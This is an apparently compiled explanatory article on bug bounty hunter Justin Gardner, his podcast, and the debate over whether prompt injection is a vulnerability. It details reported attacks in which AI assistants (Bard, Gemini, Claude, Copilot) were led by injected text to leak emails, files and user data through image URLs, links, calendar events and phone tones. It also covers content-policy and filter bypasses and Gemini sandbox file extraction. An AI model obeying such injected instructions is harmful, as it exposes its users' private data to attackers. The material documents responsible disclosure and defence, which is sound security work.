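# Justin Gardner on hacking LLM applications and prompt injection in bug bounties

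## Who is Justin Gardner, and what is the Critical Thinking podcast?

Justin Gardner, known online as Rhynorater, is a full-time bug bounty hunter, which means he lives on the rewards companies pay for finding security flaws in their products. Since January 2023 he has also hosted the *Critical Thinking – Bug Bounty Podcast*, a weekly technical show for other bug bounty hunters. Both jobs have drawn him into AI security. Companies have connected language models to email, documents and customer accounts, which gives hunters a new kind of product to attack. Hunters also now use the same models for part of their own work.

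### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and privately report security flaws in its products. Google calls its programs Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs). Each program has a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaws the company will pay for. Many companies run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and handles much of the correspondence.

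A hunter who finds a bug writes up the steps to reproduce it, usually with a working demonstration. The next step is triage, in which incoming reports are checked and ranked before the company decides what to fix and pay for. The triager repeats the steps, decides whether the flaw is real and in scope, checks whether someone has already reported it, and judges how much damage an attacker could do. Payment depends heavily on that last judgement, so a hunter can earn little from a real bug. In January 2026, Gardner, Thacker and Murtagh's *Critical Thinking* devoted an hour and three quarters to the subject, with two members of the Google Cloud VRP team explaining how their reward panel works and how a hunter can avoid a "downgrade", a cut in a report's rating.

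Bug bounty hunters aren't paid for the hours they work. In an undated interview with Bugcrowd, Gardner put a hunter's failure rate at 99.9% and told beginners to expect 200 to 500 hours of failed hacking before they succeed. Triage, the work of assessing the reports hunters send in, is hard too. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, rejects the idea that it is repetitive, hard to get wrong and fixable with more staff. Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that AI has made sending a report almost effortless, and that good and worthless reports have both multiplied about tenfold.

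A live hacking event compresses all of this into a few days or a single evening. It is an invitation-only contest in which hunters attack one company's products for a limited time. Google calls its own bugSWAT. Larger events combine several of these contests. At one in Las Vegas, more than 50 hackers took on three companies over three nights, with a new scope each evening. They reported over 150 vulnerabilities and earned over $250,000 in bounties, according to HackerOne's *What Happens in Vegas...Stays on Hacktivity*. At its own event, Salesforce paid more than $480,000 for about 220 reports of suspected flaws, an average of a little over $2,000 each, though the best report earned $32,000.

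Live hacking events end with prizes. In London, according to HackerOne's *Hackers Descend on London for First Ever UK Live Hacking Event*, the organisers triaged the final reports and paid the bounties before they gave out awards, such as those for the best bug, the most reputation earned and the Most Valuable Hacker.

### Gardner's career

Gardner began learning to program at nine. He moderated the Python section of a hacking forum and had what he described to Bugcrowd as a brief "stint on the blackhat side of things", meaning hacking without permission, before he gave it up at 16. He returned to hacking at college, where he started a cybersecurity club. Tommy DeVoss, an established bounty hunter, walked into his classroom and told him about bug bounties. Gardner has taken part in them since 2017. He and DeVoss retold the story in a March 2026 podcast episode.

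He had also worked as a developer in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and much of the web, according to Wordfence (2024), a company that sells WordPress security. He says he has had financial and geographic freedom since 2020, so he probably began hunting full-time around then. In another profile, from around the end of 2023, Wordfence credited him with two Most Valuable Hacker awards. Wordfence was a partner of the podcast at the time, and he may have won more since.

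Gardner specialises in client-side flaws, which are flaws in the code that runs in a visitor's browser rather than on the company's server. He told Bugcrowd that he is drawn to chaining, which means combining several weaknesses, each nearly worthless alone, into one serious attack. His example of an underrated flaw is client-side path traversal. An attacker adds extra path characters to a link, and when the victim opens it, the page's own script sends its request to a different part of the server than the developer intended. The server accepts the request because it comes from the victim's logged-in browser. Gardner expects this flaw to replace cross-site request forgery, an older way of making a victim's browser send unwanted requests, as one of the main client-side flaws within five years. His expertise applies fairly directly to AI products because most chatbots and assistants display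 their answers in a browser.

### What prompt injection means

An LLM application is a product built around a large language model, often with access to a user's data and to tools such as email. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, one of which is a newsletter from a garden shop. The shop has written in the newsletter, in white letters on a white background, that any AI reading it should end its summary by recommending the shop's tulip bulbs, and the assistant does so.

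This is indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, and it is indirect here because the text was in material the model read on the user's behalf, such as an email, a document or a web page. The owner typed nothing unusual and never saw the line. The attack can work because the model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the newsletter as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority.

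So far the shop has gained an advertisement. Suppose the hidden line also contained an instruction to look up the owner's next dentist appointment, add the date to a web address belonging to the shop, and open that address. The date would appear in the shop's server logs. This is data exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to a place the attacker controls. A dentist appointment is among the least sensitive things an attacker could take from an inbox.

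An attacker's potential gain depends on the data and tools the model can access. 404 Media's *Hackers Asked Meta AI To Let Them In. It Worked* describes how hackers asked Meta's chatbot to change the email address on an Instagram account they were targeting. The chatbot changed it, and the hackers didn't need any hidden text. Whoever controls that address can usually reset the account's password.

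### The podcast and its turn to AI

Gardner and Joel Margolis, a hacker known as teknogeek, released the first episode of *Critical Thinking* on 9 January 2023. Margolis was still co-hosting in November 2024. By mid-2025 the hosts were Gardner and Joseph Thacker (rez0), the co-host most closely associated with the show's AI material. Brandyn Murtagh (gr3pme) was already writing HackerNotes, the show's written episode summaries, when Gardner interviewed him in episode 91 (2024) about getting from nothing to live hacking events in nine months. Gardner announced him as the newest co-host in episode 143, on 9 October 2025. By 11 June 2026 the show had reached 178 episodes and roughly 220 hours.

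*Critical Thinking* covered AI almost from the beginning. Episode 5, released on 2 February 2023, was titled "AI Security, Hacking WiFi, the New XSS Hunter, and more". The podcast began covering AI at length in 2025, when Thacker started a three-part series on hacking AI in episode 117. That summer, episode 129, "Is this how Bug Bounty Ends?", covered hackbots, the podcast's word for AI agents that look for security flaws with little or no human help. Late in the year, Gardner gave a crash course on the podcast about the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data.

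AI became a frequent subject of the podcast in 2026. Of the twenty episodes between 29 January and 11 June, seven have AI, a particular model or a hackbot in the title, including "HackerOne Training AI on Bug Bounty Data?" and "Bug Bounty is Dead and AI Killed it." Other episodes discuss AI without mentioning it in the title. Episode 161, whose title refers to cross-consumer attacks and telephone tones, covers a write-up on getting data out of Google's Gemini through a phone call. In episode 178, the second half of a conversation with the hunter BruteCat, Gardner and colleagues discuss hacking Google's AI. Its title refers to the $600,000 BruteCat made in about three months. The podcast also continued to cover older topics, and when Gardner recorded alone in April 2026, he talked about clickjacking, cookies and capital letters.

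### Who pays, and for what

Gardner may be right about what companies should pay for, but he earns bounties, so he has a direct financial interest in wide scopes and high rewards, including for AI flaws.

The podcast has its own income from subscriptions and sponsors. Its 2026 show notes offer subscriptions on the chat platform Discord at $5, $10 and $25, with private masterclasses, tools, exploits and unredacted bug reports for premium subscribers. ThreatLocker, a security software company, sponsored many of that year's episodes. Adobe, another sponsor, offered listeners a 10% bonus on bounties for AI vulnerabilities, at first in the AI features of Acrobat and Express and later in Adobe Stock and Lightroom. Google Cloud's VRP promised extra merchandise to anyone who mentioned the podcast in a rewarded report. Links to articles by YesWeHack, a bounty platform, are tagged as sponsored. The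 show therefore takes money or favours from several of the organisations whose programs its hosts discuss.

In May 2026 the hosts also began advertising CTBB Pentests. A pentest, or penetration test, is an attack that a company commissions on its own systems, normally for an agreed fee, whereas a bounty hunter is paid only for valid bugs. Three months earlier, Gardner and Thacker had questioned Alex Rice, HackerOne's founder and chief technology officer, about his company's plan to sell pentests by AI agents. The podcast's business now competes in that market, so it benefits if customers believe that human testers are worth hiring.

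The remaining interest concerns Caido, a program that sits between a tester's browser and a website so that the tester can read and alter the traffic. Shift is a plugin that adds an AI model to Caido to write attack strings, search queries and rules for changing requests. Fugulin's *Shift Acquisition* (2025) announced that Caido had bought Shift in July 2025 and made it free for paying customers, and that Thacker had joined the company as an AI adviser as part of the deal. Caido's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) also records the purchase. Fugulin does not mention Gardner or say who built or previously owned the plugin, so it is unclear whether Gardner had a stake in Shift or gained from the sale. Gardner lists both Shift and Caido among his favourite tools.

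Thacker advises Caido and worked with the company on an add-on that lets AI agents operate its program. He presented the add-on on Caido's site in *Announcing AI-driven Caido* (Thacker, 2026), and the podcast linked to that post in its notes a few days later. When he recommends AI agents for hacking on the podcast, he therefore has a tie to a company that sells tools for them.

### Telling Gardner's views from his co-hosts'

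*Critical Thinking* has three hosts and regular guests, so an opinion voiced on it may belong to any of five or six people. The show notes seldom make clear whose it is, because they list topics, links and timestamps and usually say "we". For example, Gardner's verdict isn't clear from the notes for the episode on the death of bug bounty. They describe a talk about AI's negative effects, followed by the question of whether it is over "or are we so back", and list a chapter called "Hopium/Copium".

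The HackerNotes are no more reliable as a guide to Gardner's wording, since Murtagh was writing them by October 2024. Gardner is also absent from some episodes. Thacker and Murtagh hosted episode 160, which includes a segment on a "magic string" that stops Anthropic's Claude from responding. Murtagh alone hosted episode 169, which has a chapter on communication between AI agents.

The transcripts in the *Critical Thinking* feed are better evidence, since they can show who made a remark when they label the speakers. For Gardner's solo episodes, any transcript is enough. The Bugcrowd interview also quotes him directly, including on AI, which he wants hackers to build into their work as soon as possible. The title of episode 175 includes "Rhyno's Hackbot Setup", so the setup is Gardner's, but according to the notes the hosts compared setups and results, so a result from that conversation could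 be his or a co-host's.

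## How do Gardner and his partners get private data out of LLM applications?

Gardner and his partners look for an automatic action by an AI assistant that contacts an outside server, then get the model to include private data in the request. In their best-documented attack, on Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, displaying a picture was enough to send the text of an email to a server they controlled. Google has since renamed Bard to Gemini and blocked that method. Other researchers kept finding new ones through 2026, in Gemini and rival products.

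### Google's 2023 bugSWAT

Google opened its LLM bugSWAT in June 2023 to fewer than 20 hunters, and Gardner and Thacker both won places. In August, when many hackers were in Las Vegas for the DEF CON conference, Google let participants bring a guest, and Thacker brought Roni Carta, known as Lupin. The record of who did what comes from Carta's own write-up, *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (2024).

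Four hunters spent a day in a hotel suite with Google's bug bounty team, whose engineers could check the source code and tell them whether an idea was worth pursuing. Google then extended the contest to the end of September. The extension mattered because Google had not yet released the feature behind the hunters' best-paid find.

### How the email leak worked

In September Gardner and Carta were in Japan, where they had attended a live hacking event for PayPal. Thacker messaged them 20 minutes after Google announced Bard Extensions, which let Bard read a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Gardner was out for a walk, so Carta started without him in the hotel lobby.

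Carta noticed that Bard's page rendered Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Chatbots use it for headings and bold type, but it can also display an image from a given web address. The browser fetches the image without a click from the user, and any text added to the end of the address reaches the server too, as the dentist appointment reached the garden shop. Carta planned to have Bard read an email and write an image address with the email's text on the end, so that the browser would send the text to the server when it fetched the image.

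His test image didn't load because of Bard's content security policy. A website sends this kind of policy with a page to tell the browser which domains it may load scripts, images and other material from, mainly to limit the damage if an attacker inserts something into the page. Bard's policy allowed images from Google's domains and very few others, so the browser would not contact Carta's server.

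Gardner walked into the lobby around then, and Carta told him the policy had ruined everything. Gardner read the list of permitted domains and saw that Google Cloud used one of them for its customers' servers, so anyone who rented a server from Google could receive image requests that Bard's policy allowed. He rented a server and wrote a short program to receive the stolen text, while Carta wrote the instructions for Bard.

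Bard now refused to answer. The two had changed only the domain, so they concluded that a filter was checking the domain. Gardner knew from earlier policy bypasses that Google's main domain, which was also on the list, had a path that forwarded visitors to other addresses. They began the image address with that domain and path, and wrote part of the customer domain in an encoding that browsers decode but the filter evidently didn't. The text of the email arrived on Gardner's server.

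Google's policy failed because it allowed a whole domain on which strangers could rent space, and the filter because it matched only one spelling. Gardner contributed client-side work, which he already specialised in and which required almost no knowledge of language models. Google paid $20,000 for the report, plus $1,337 for the third-coolest bug of the event.

### Reaching a victim

In the demonstration, the testers typed the instructions into Bard themselves. An attacker can't type into a victim's chatbot, so a real attack would also have needed an indirect prompt injection to deliver the instructions.

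Thacker was meanwhile working on that step with two researchers, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how they put the instructions in a Google Doc, which an attacker can share with people who never asked for it. When Bard read the document, it copied the first 20 words of the user's conversation into an image address. They got past the content security policy with Google Apps Script, which lets anyone run small programs on a Google domain.

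Their document leaked chat text, while Gardner and Carta leaked email. Together, the two teams demonstrated every step needed for a shared document to leak a stranger's inbox, but neither showed the whole attack. Carta says they came up with the idea without communicating.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The policy hadn't changed and images still loaded, so Embrace The Red inferred that Google had begun filtering data out of the image addresses, which would have left the wide list of trusted domains in place.

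### The team's other finds

Most of the other bugs Carta describes were ordinary web flaws. Thacker had found one in Bard's image feature before the Las Vegas meeting. When a user uploaded a picture, the browser sent Bard the path to the stored file, and Bard did not check whether the file belonged to that user. With another user's path, Thacker could get Bard to describe that user's picture and read out any text in it. He tested this with a path copied from the other account's traffic, and Carta does not explain how an attacker would get a stranger's path.

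The second flaw was in the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their Google servers. Each query carried a signature to stop anyone altering it, but the signature did not cover itself, so Carta and Thacker could add any number of copies of it. The server took about 0.9 seconds to answer a query with 10 copies. With Google's permission, they then tried a million, which took 109 seconds. Carta thought the flaw was unlikely to take down Google's systems. Google paid $1,000 for it and added $5,000 for the coolest bug of the event.

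Thacker then asked the engineers in the room whether the team could forge a signature. One of them checked the code and found that it contained the secret key, which was a sentence rather than a random string. The engineers debated in front of the hunters whether to pay a bounty for a question, and settled on $1,000.

The team made about $50,000. Carta lists individual payments totalling $28,337, so more than $21,000 came from reports whose payouts he doesn't give, possibly including the image flaw. Thacker finished first in the contest, Carta second and Gardner third.

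### Gardner at Google's later events

Gardner and Carta returned to the Las Vegas bugSWAT in 2024 and won the Most Valuable Hacker award. They had early access to a version of Gemini that could run Python code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate that code from Google's other systems. Google offered up to $100,000 for escaping it. Carta (2025) writes in *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that a Google engineer suggested looking instead for things inside the sandbox that shouldn't have been there.

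They found a 579-megabyte program in the sandbox. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they could not send the file out, but users could see the output of code they ran there. They printed the program as text in pieces of about 10 megabytes and reassembled it on their own computer.

The title of Carta's post overstates the result. The program contained Google source code, but Google's security team had approved that code for release before the launch. The actual leak was a set of internal files that define how Google's systems structure their messages, including one that sets out how the company classifies user data. An automatic step in Google's build process had unnecessarily added these files to the program. They held no user data. Carta doesn't say what Google paid.

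The pair also tried prompt injection. Gemini plans a task by prompting itself, and for some tasks it opens a more privileged sandbox that can use tools such as Google Flights. They planted instructions in the planning stage and occasionally reached what appeared to be this sandbox. They hoped to use it to read files on Google's internal systems, but Google found in its review that the function they needed wasn't available from there.

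Gardner and Thacker also went to a Google live hacking event in Korea in 2026. They discussed it in the 16 April episode of the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast. The episode's title mentions Claude Code and websockets, which keep a connection open between browser and server. The episode notes don't list any findings, prizes or placings.

### From one leak to a method

The Bard attack needed access to private data, a way to get instructions to the model, and a way to send the data out. The podcast has since covered each of these in other products, though much of the research came from other people.

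Thacker covered the subject most systematically in his 2025 series on hacking AI applications (episodes 117, 123 and 126). He began with groundwork and reconnaissance, according to the notes to Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Vulnus ex Machina* (2025). Reconnaissance is mapping a target before attacking it, and for an assistant that would normally mean finding out what it can read and do. The final part had chapters on AI flaws at Google and on invisible prompt injection, which uses characters that a model reads but a screen doesn't show. The notes also link to Thacker's February 2025 written guide to hacking AI agents.

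Gardner's own contribution was a 32-minute episode in November 2025 on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's creators, says in *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025) that it lets people outside the original development team extend an AI application. This also means that the model reads text from outsiders' servers. When a tool returns a result, the application adds it to the material the model works from, and *MCP Security 101 Guide* (Practical DevSecOps, 2026) calls this the boundary that teams miss. They encrypt the connection and check the login, but still let outside text influence what the model does next.

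Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *MCP Hacking Guide* (2025) has chapters on the protocol's tools (functions the model can call), resources (documents it can read), "roots" (folders an application exposes to a server) and "sampling" (which lets a server send the application a request to run the model). Each could give an attacker something to read or a way to send instructions. The chapter list doesn't show which Gardner considers most dangerous, and no published transcript of the episode was found.

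In episode 161, which he presented alone, Gardner covered a Gemini phone-call leak by researchers at Starstrike. Each keypad tone stands for a digit, so an assistant that can place a call can in principle send data as tones to whoever answers. A content security policy has no effect on a phone call. In the Korea episode, Gardner and colleagues also revisited "Old AI Exfils", meaning earlier ways of getting data out.

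Language models don't respond the same way every time, which makes these attacks unreliable. Rehberger needed ten attempts to get his document right, and Gardner and Carta reached the privileged sandbox only occasionally. In episode 174, the hosts discussed another Starstrike write-up, on making prompt injection "deterministic" through feedback loops in the user's browser. A low success rate matters much less if the attack can detect whether it worked and try again.

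Episode 175 had a segment on prompt injection through the "q param", the part of a web address that often carries a search or a question. If a chatbot accepts its first question this way, an attacker can put instructions in a link, and the victim only has to open it. That would supply the step missing from the 2023 email demonstration.

### Which ways out have companies closed?

In Gemini, Google has closed the image route that Gardner and Carta used. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini no longer displays images from external addresses. Gemini also removes suspicious links from answers and asks the user to confirm some risky actions. Tenable, a security company, tested Gemini that year and agreed that Google had restricted leaks through images and ordinary links.

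Tenable got data out anyway by having Gemini put the user's saved information and location into the address of a web page, then visit that page with its browsing tool, as Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes. Google has fixed this flaw and two related ones, according to Tenable's *The Trifecta*.

In January 2026 another company, Miggo Security, extracted private data through Google Calendar. An invitation's description contained instructions that led Gemini to create a new event summarizing the user's private meetings, which the attacker could read. Blocking images or checking links would not have prevented this, because the data never left Google Calendar. *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026) reported the fix.

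Outside Google, companies have repeated the mistake in Bard's content security policy. The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, has collected several cases:

- Salesforce's policy trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customers' sales leads. Sasi Levi, one of the finders, discussed the flaw on the podcast in December 2025.
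- The email program Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts Google Forms. A form can save data from the address used to open it, so attackers could collect emails in a form of their own. Superhuman fixed this in January 2026.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but Anthropic's own was among them. Researchers had the agent upload a user's files there with the attacker's account key.

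Approving a domain therefore protects data only if attackers can't receive anything through it, which is rarely true of large domains with many services.

A stricter defence is to stop the model from composing web addresses. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got round this with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude followed the links to spell out the user's name, and also revealed their home city and employer. In response, Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched. Claude's web tool lost a useful ability, but the fix doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

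Willison favours this kind of fix. He argues that a leak requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, and that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. He rejects defences that work only most of the time, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

Google uses both kinds of defence. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google's April 2026 account lists fixed rules for cleaning up addresses and for which tools may follow one another. It also lists classifiers, which are models trained to spot malicious text, and further training of Gemini to ignore injected instructions. Google does not expect a permanent fix, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach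 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Nicolas Lidzborski works on securing Gemini in Google Workspace. A summary of his talk, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (Lidzborski, 2026), calls reactive filtering fundamentally futile and recommends building controls into the system around the model.

Google still relies on filtering for some fixes. In June 2026, SafeBreach (2026) showed that text injected through ordinary phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could make Gemini open a web address, start a Zoom video stream of the victim, and store false information in its long-term memory. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported that Google responded by improving its classifiers, and that the researchers found no sign that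 anyone had used the attack. Better classifiers make such messages less likely to get through, but Gemini can still open web addresses and start other apps.

Outsiders can't always tell which kind of fix Google chose. After Google repaired GeminiJack, another indirect injection flaw, Levi told SC Media that the company had not disclosed the technical details. Levi's employer, Noma Security, found the flaw and sponsored the podcast episode about it.

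Even the image route remains open in some products. In May 2026 Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking permission. Those emails could contain external images, so opening an email could send an attacker working download links to the user's files. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more ways to steal data through Copilot without a click from the victim.

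## Is prompt injection itself a bug, and what should companies pay for?

In November 2025 Thacker argued that prompt injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered, and that the bug is whatever the application then lets the model do. His friend Daniel Miessler, a security writer, replied that the injection is itself a vulnerability. They disagree less about what companies should pay for. Both think that a hunter who reports only "prompt injection" hasn't reported enough, and Google's rules lead to a similar result. Gardner's podcast discussed the question about two weeks later, but his own answer isn't on record.

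### Thacker's argument

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker says he no longer treats prompt injection as a stand-alone flaw. He imagines an application that lets people chat with their email.

He then describes three attacks. Each begins with an email containing "notes for AI", which are instructions for the model to do something extra when it summarizes the inbox and to include a login code. The first attack leaks the summary through an image address, as Gardner and Carta's attack did. In the second, the model emails the summary to the attacker. In the third, the model opens a web page with the summary in the address.

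The injected text is almost the same each time, but the repairs differ. For the image attack, the application can ask the user before it loads anything from outside, or load images only from a few trusted domains. For the email attack, it can require the user to approve every outgoing message. For the web attack, the developer can ban web requests, require approval for them, or let the model open only addresses that the user supplied. Each repair stops one attack and leaves the other two working, so Thacker counts three bugs. None of them stops the model from following the attacker's instructions, which he thinks may be impossible to prevent.

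Many developers instead use the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model, to tell it to ignore commands in outside text. Thacker recommends this but says attackers can usually get around it.

He estimates that his argument fits around 95% of cases. His exception is an AI that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs can tell the AI to ignore a break-in. The developer has no dangerous permission to remove, because the product's job is to judge what it reads, and having a person check every log would defeat its purpose. Thacker accepts that in such cases the injection itself is probably the vulnerability. The company can improve its instructions, filters and training, but has to accept the remaining risk.

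The 95% is an estimate, and Thacker gives no count to support it. The exception may also be larger than he allows, since it seems to cover any product whose answers people act on without checking, such as one that ranks job applications. His heading, "The Real Bug is the Impact of the Injection", is a bigger problem, because his three attacks all have the same impact. In each one, the same summary reaches the same attacker. The attacks differ in the action the application permitted, so his examples support counting bugs by permitted action, which can give a different number from counting them by harm.

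### Miessler's reply

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, thinks prompt injection should be called a vulnerability for consistency with SQL injection, a well-known web flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type commands and the database will run them. The security industry calls this a vulnerability and lists it as CWE-89 in its standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It happens because the database can't separate the developer's query from the visitor's data. Similarly, a language model can't reliably separate its instructions from the text of an email.

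Miessler expects the objection that accepting text is simply a condition of using a language model. He compares this to the Pope having to walk among thousands of people. Being that close to a crowd is a vulnerability even if the job requires it, and a punch or a poisoning is the attack that exploits it. People who call it a vulnerability may keep looking for another way to do the job, such as a hologram or a body double, while those who call it part of the role will stop looking. For language models, he suggests, the search might lead to signed instructions or to hardware that keeps instructions and data apart.

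The comparison with SQL injection is weakest on repairs. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately. Miessler acknowledges in a note that ordinary language has no similar separation, and says this makes prompt injection the worse problem. That is a fair reason to worry about it, but developers still can't tell from the label what to change.

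The comparison also fails for counting bugs. An SQL injection vulnerability is in a particular query, so a website with two vulnerable queries has two bugs. The confusion Miessler describes is in the model, so every feature built on that model shares it. By his definition, an email assistant might have only one prompt injection vulnerability for as long as it exists, however many attacks hunters find.

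Miessler doesn't propose to run a bounty program that way. In another note he says that many hunters submit prompt injection without explaining how anyone could exploit it, which causes trouble for triage teams. He thinks a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because a program exists to fix specific, acute problems. A company's own security team has to consider everything that could go wrong. Most of the dispute comes from this difference. Miessler is describing the risk of putting a language model in a product at all, while Thacker wants to know which specific flaw a report would have the company fix. Thacker's approach is more useful for deciding payments.

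### The debate on the podcast

The podcast covered the subject on 11 December 2025, in episode 152. Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *GeminiJack and Agentic Security with Sasi Levi* (2025) includes, according to its notes, a debate on whether prompt injection is "a real Vuln", and the final chapter, titled with that question, is about 20 minutes long. The notes link to Miessler's essay but don't identify which hosts were present or who took which side, and there appears to be no public transcript. Thacker's view is known from his own post, but Gardner's and Levi's are not known.

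Noma Security, which employs Levi and sponsored the episode, sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers see prompt injection as a permanent danger they need help with. Even so, the Salesforce leak Levi discussed in the same episode fits Thacker's account well. Injected text carried the instructions, but the part Salesforce could fix was the expired domain.

The show had made this distinction before. The notes to the second part of Thacker's series, from May 2025 (Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast, *Hacking AI Series*, 2025), list a chapter called "Delivery and impactful action" and mention a "taxonomy of impact".

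### Two hunters and one hidden paragraph

Suppose an email assistant can display images and send messages. Ana hides a paragraph in an email that makes the assistant copy the user's latest messages into an image address, and she reports the leak. A week later, Ben reports the same paragraph with a different last line, which makes the assistant write to the user's contacts and ask them for money.

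If the company treats the injection as the bug, Ana gets a bounty and Ben's report is a duplicate, which normally earns nothing. The company may then block outside images, close both reports and leave Ben's attack working. If it instead treats each action the assistant was free to take as a bug, it pays both of them and makes two repairs.

Thacker says this has been happening to him and his friends. Some program managers and developers, he says, see "Prompt Injection" in several reports and treat them as duplicates, although the flaws and fixes are different. He doesn't name the friends or say how much they lost, so his post doesn't show how common the problem is or whether it has affected Gardner. He also has a financial interest in the answer, since more separate bugs mean more bounties. He advises hunters to put the actual flaw in the title, for example "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image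 Rendering" for a report like Ana's or "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" for one like Ben's.

Thacker's reasoning can also cost hunters money. Suppose Chloe hides her text in a calendar invitation and uses Ana's image address to get the data out. Her way in is new, but the permitted action and the repair are the same, so by that reasoning her report is a duplicate of Ana's, even if nobody at the company had thought about calendar invitations.

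Ana's and Ben's attacks seem better counted as two bugs, even if the company can stop both with one change. If it trains a filter to recognise the hidden paragraph, it has some excuse for paying once. Google responded to the phone-notification attack on Gemini in roughly this way. But a filter catches wording, and the assistant can still load the image and send the mail, so a hunter who rephrases the paragraph may be able to make both attacks work again.

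### What Google pays for

Google first published criteria for AI bugs in October 2023 (Google, 2023). The criteria excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, when hunters used them in their own sessions. They also excluded hallucinations, which are false answers that a model makes up. Google's reason was that its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting such content. Getting a model to reveal its initial instructions counted only if they contained sensitive information.

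One of Google's 2023 criteria covered Thacker's exception almost exactly. It accepted prompt injection into any tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect victims. A line in a log that makes an AI miss a break-in would seem to qualify.

Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, along with other security measures. Google's program for abuse had previously covered AI bugs. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google employees, Parsons and Bennett, who admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The most serious of the new program's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

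Google's rewards depend on the harm and the product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The flagship tier covers the Gemini apps, AI features in Search, and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. An attack that changes a victim's account or data there earns up to $20,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $30,000. The same attack earns up to $15,000 in the standard tier, which includes the developer tool AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products. If Ana and Ben had attacked Gmail, and Google had classed Ben's fraudulent emails as a change to the account, Ana could have earned up to $15,000 and Ben up to $20,000 before bonuses. Treating Ben's report as a duplicate could therefore cost him more than Ana earned.

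The program also covers theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and some denial-of-service and phishing attacks. A single panel considers each report under both the security and the abuse tables and pays the higher amount, so choosing the wrong category doesn't reduce a hunter's reward.

Google's AI bug bounty program evidently pays for what a prompt injection does to a victim, not for simply getting a model to follow the wrong instructions. According to OODA Loop's *googles ai bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k*, Google's examples include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Two Google employees described the program similarly at the DEF CON conference in 2026. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft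 and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection among the things the program covers. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope, which is too broad for prompt injection.

Google leaves out content problems because, it says, a reward program is meant to bring in security vulnerabilities and abuse issues and isn't "the right format" for complaints about what a model writes. It wants users to report those through the product, with details of the model and the context. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, since someone who coaxes forbidden text out of a chatbot in their own session has no victim. It is less convincing when an outsider changes what somebody else reads. The garden shop with the hidden advertisement took no data and changed no account, so reporting it would probably earn nothing under these rules. Reporting a fake warning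 in the name of the user's bank, planted in the same way, might also earn nothing.

Google's categories determine what a bug is worth, but they don't settle every argument about duplicates either. Thacker's three email attacks would all count as data theft, although each needs its own fix, so someone still has to decide whether to count them as one bug or three.

Google's 2023 payment to Gardner and Carta fits the same pattern. Google can't have been paying for a new way to inject text, because they typed the instructions into Bard themselves.

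Google paid hunters less per report for AI flaws than for cloud flaws at its 2025 hacking events. In April it held its first bugSWAT devoted to AI, in Tokyo. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or somewhat under $6,000 a report. The cloud event in June paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, about $12,300 each. Part of the gap may exist because a single cloud flaw can expose many customers at once. When Google opened its AI program that October, it said it had paid just over $430,000 for AI bugs so far. If it counted both totals the same way, nearly all of that money came from the Tokyo event.

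### Google Cloud and Adobe

Google Cloud has its own program. A March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in principle covers any cloud service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. It excludes Workspace, so a hunter who got data out of Gmail through an assistant would have had to report it elsewhere.

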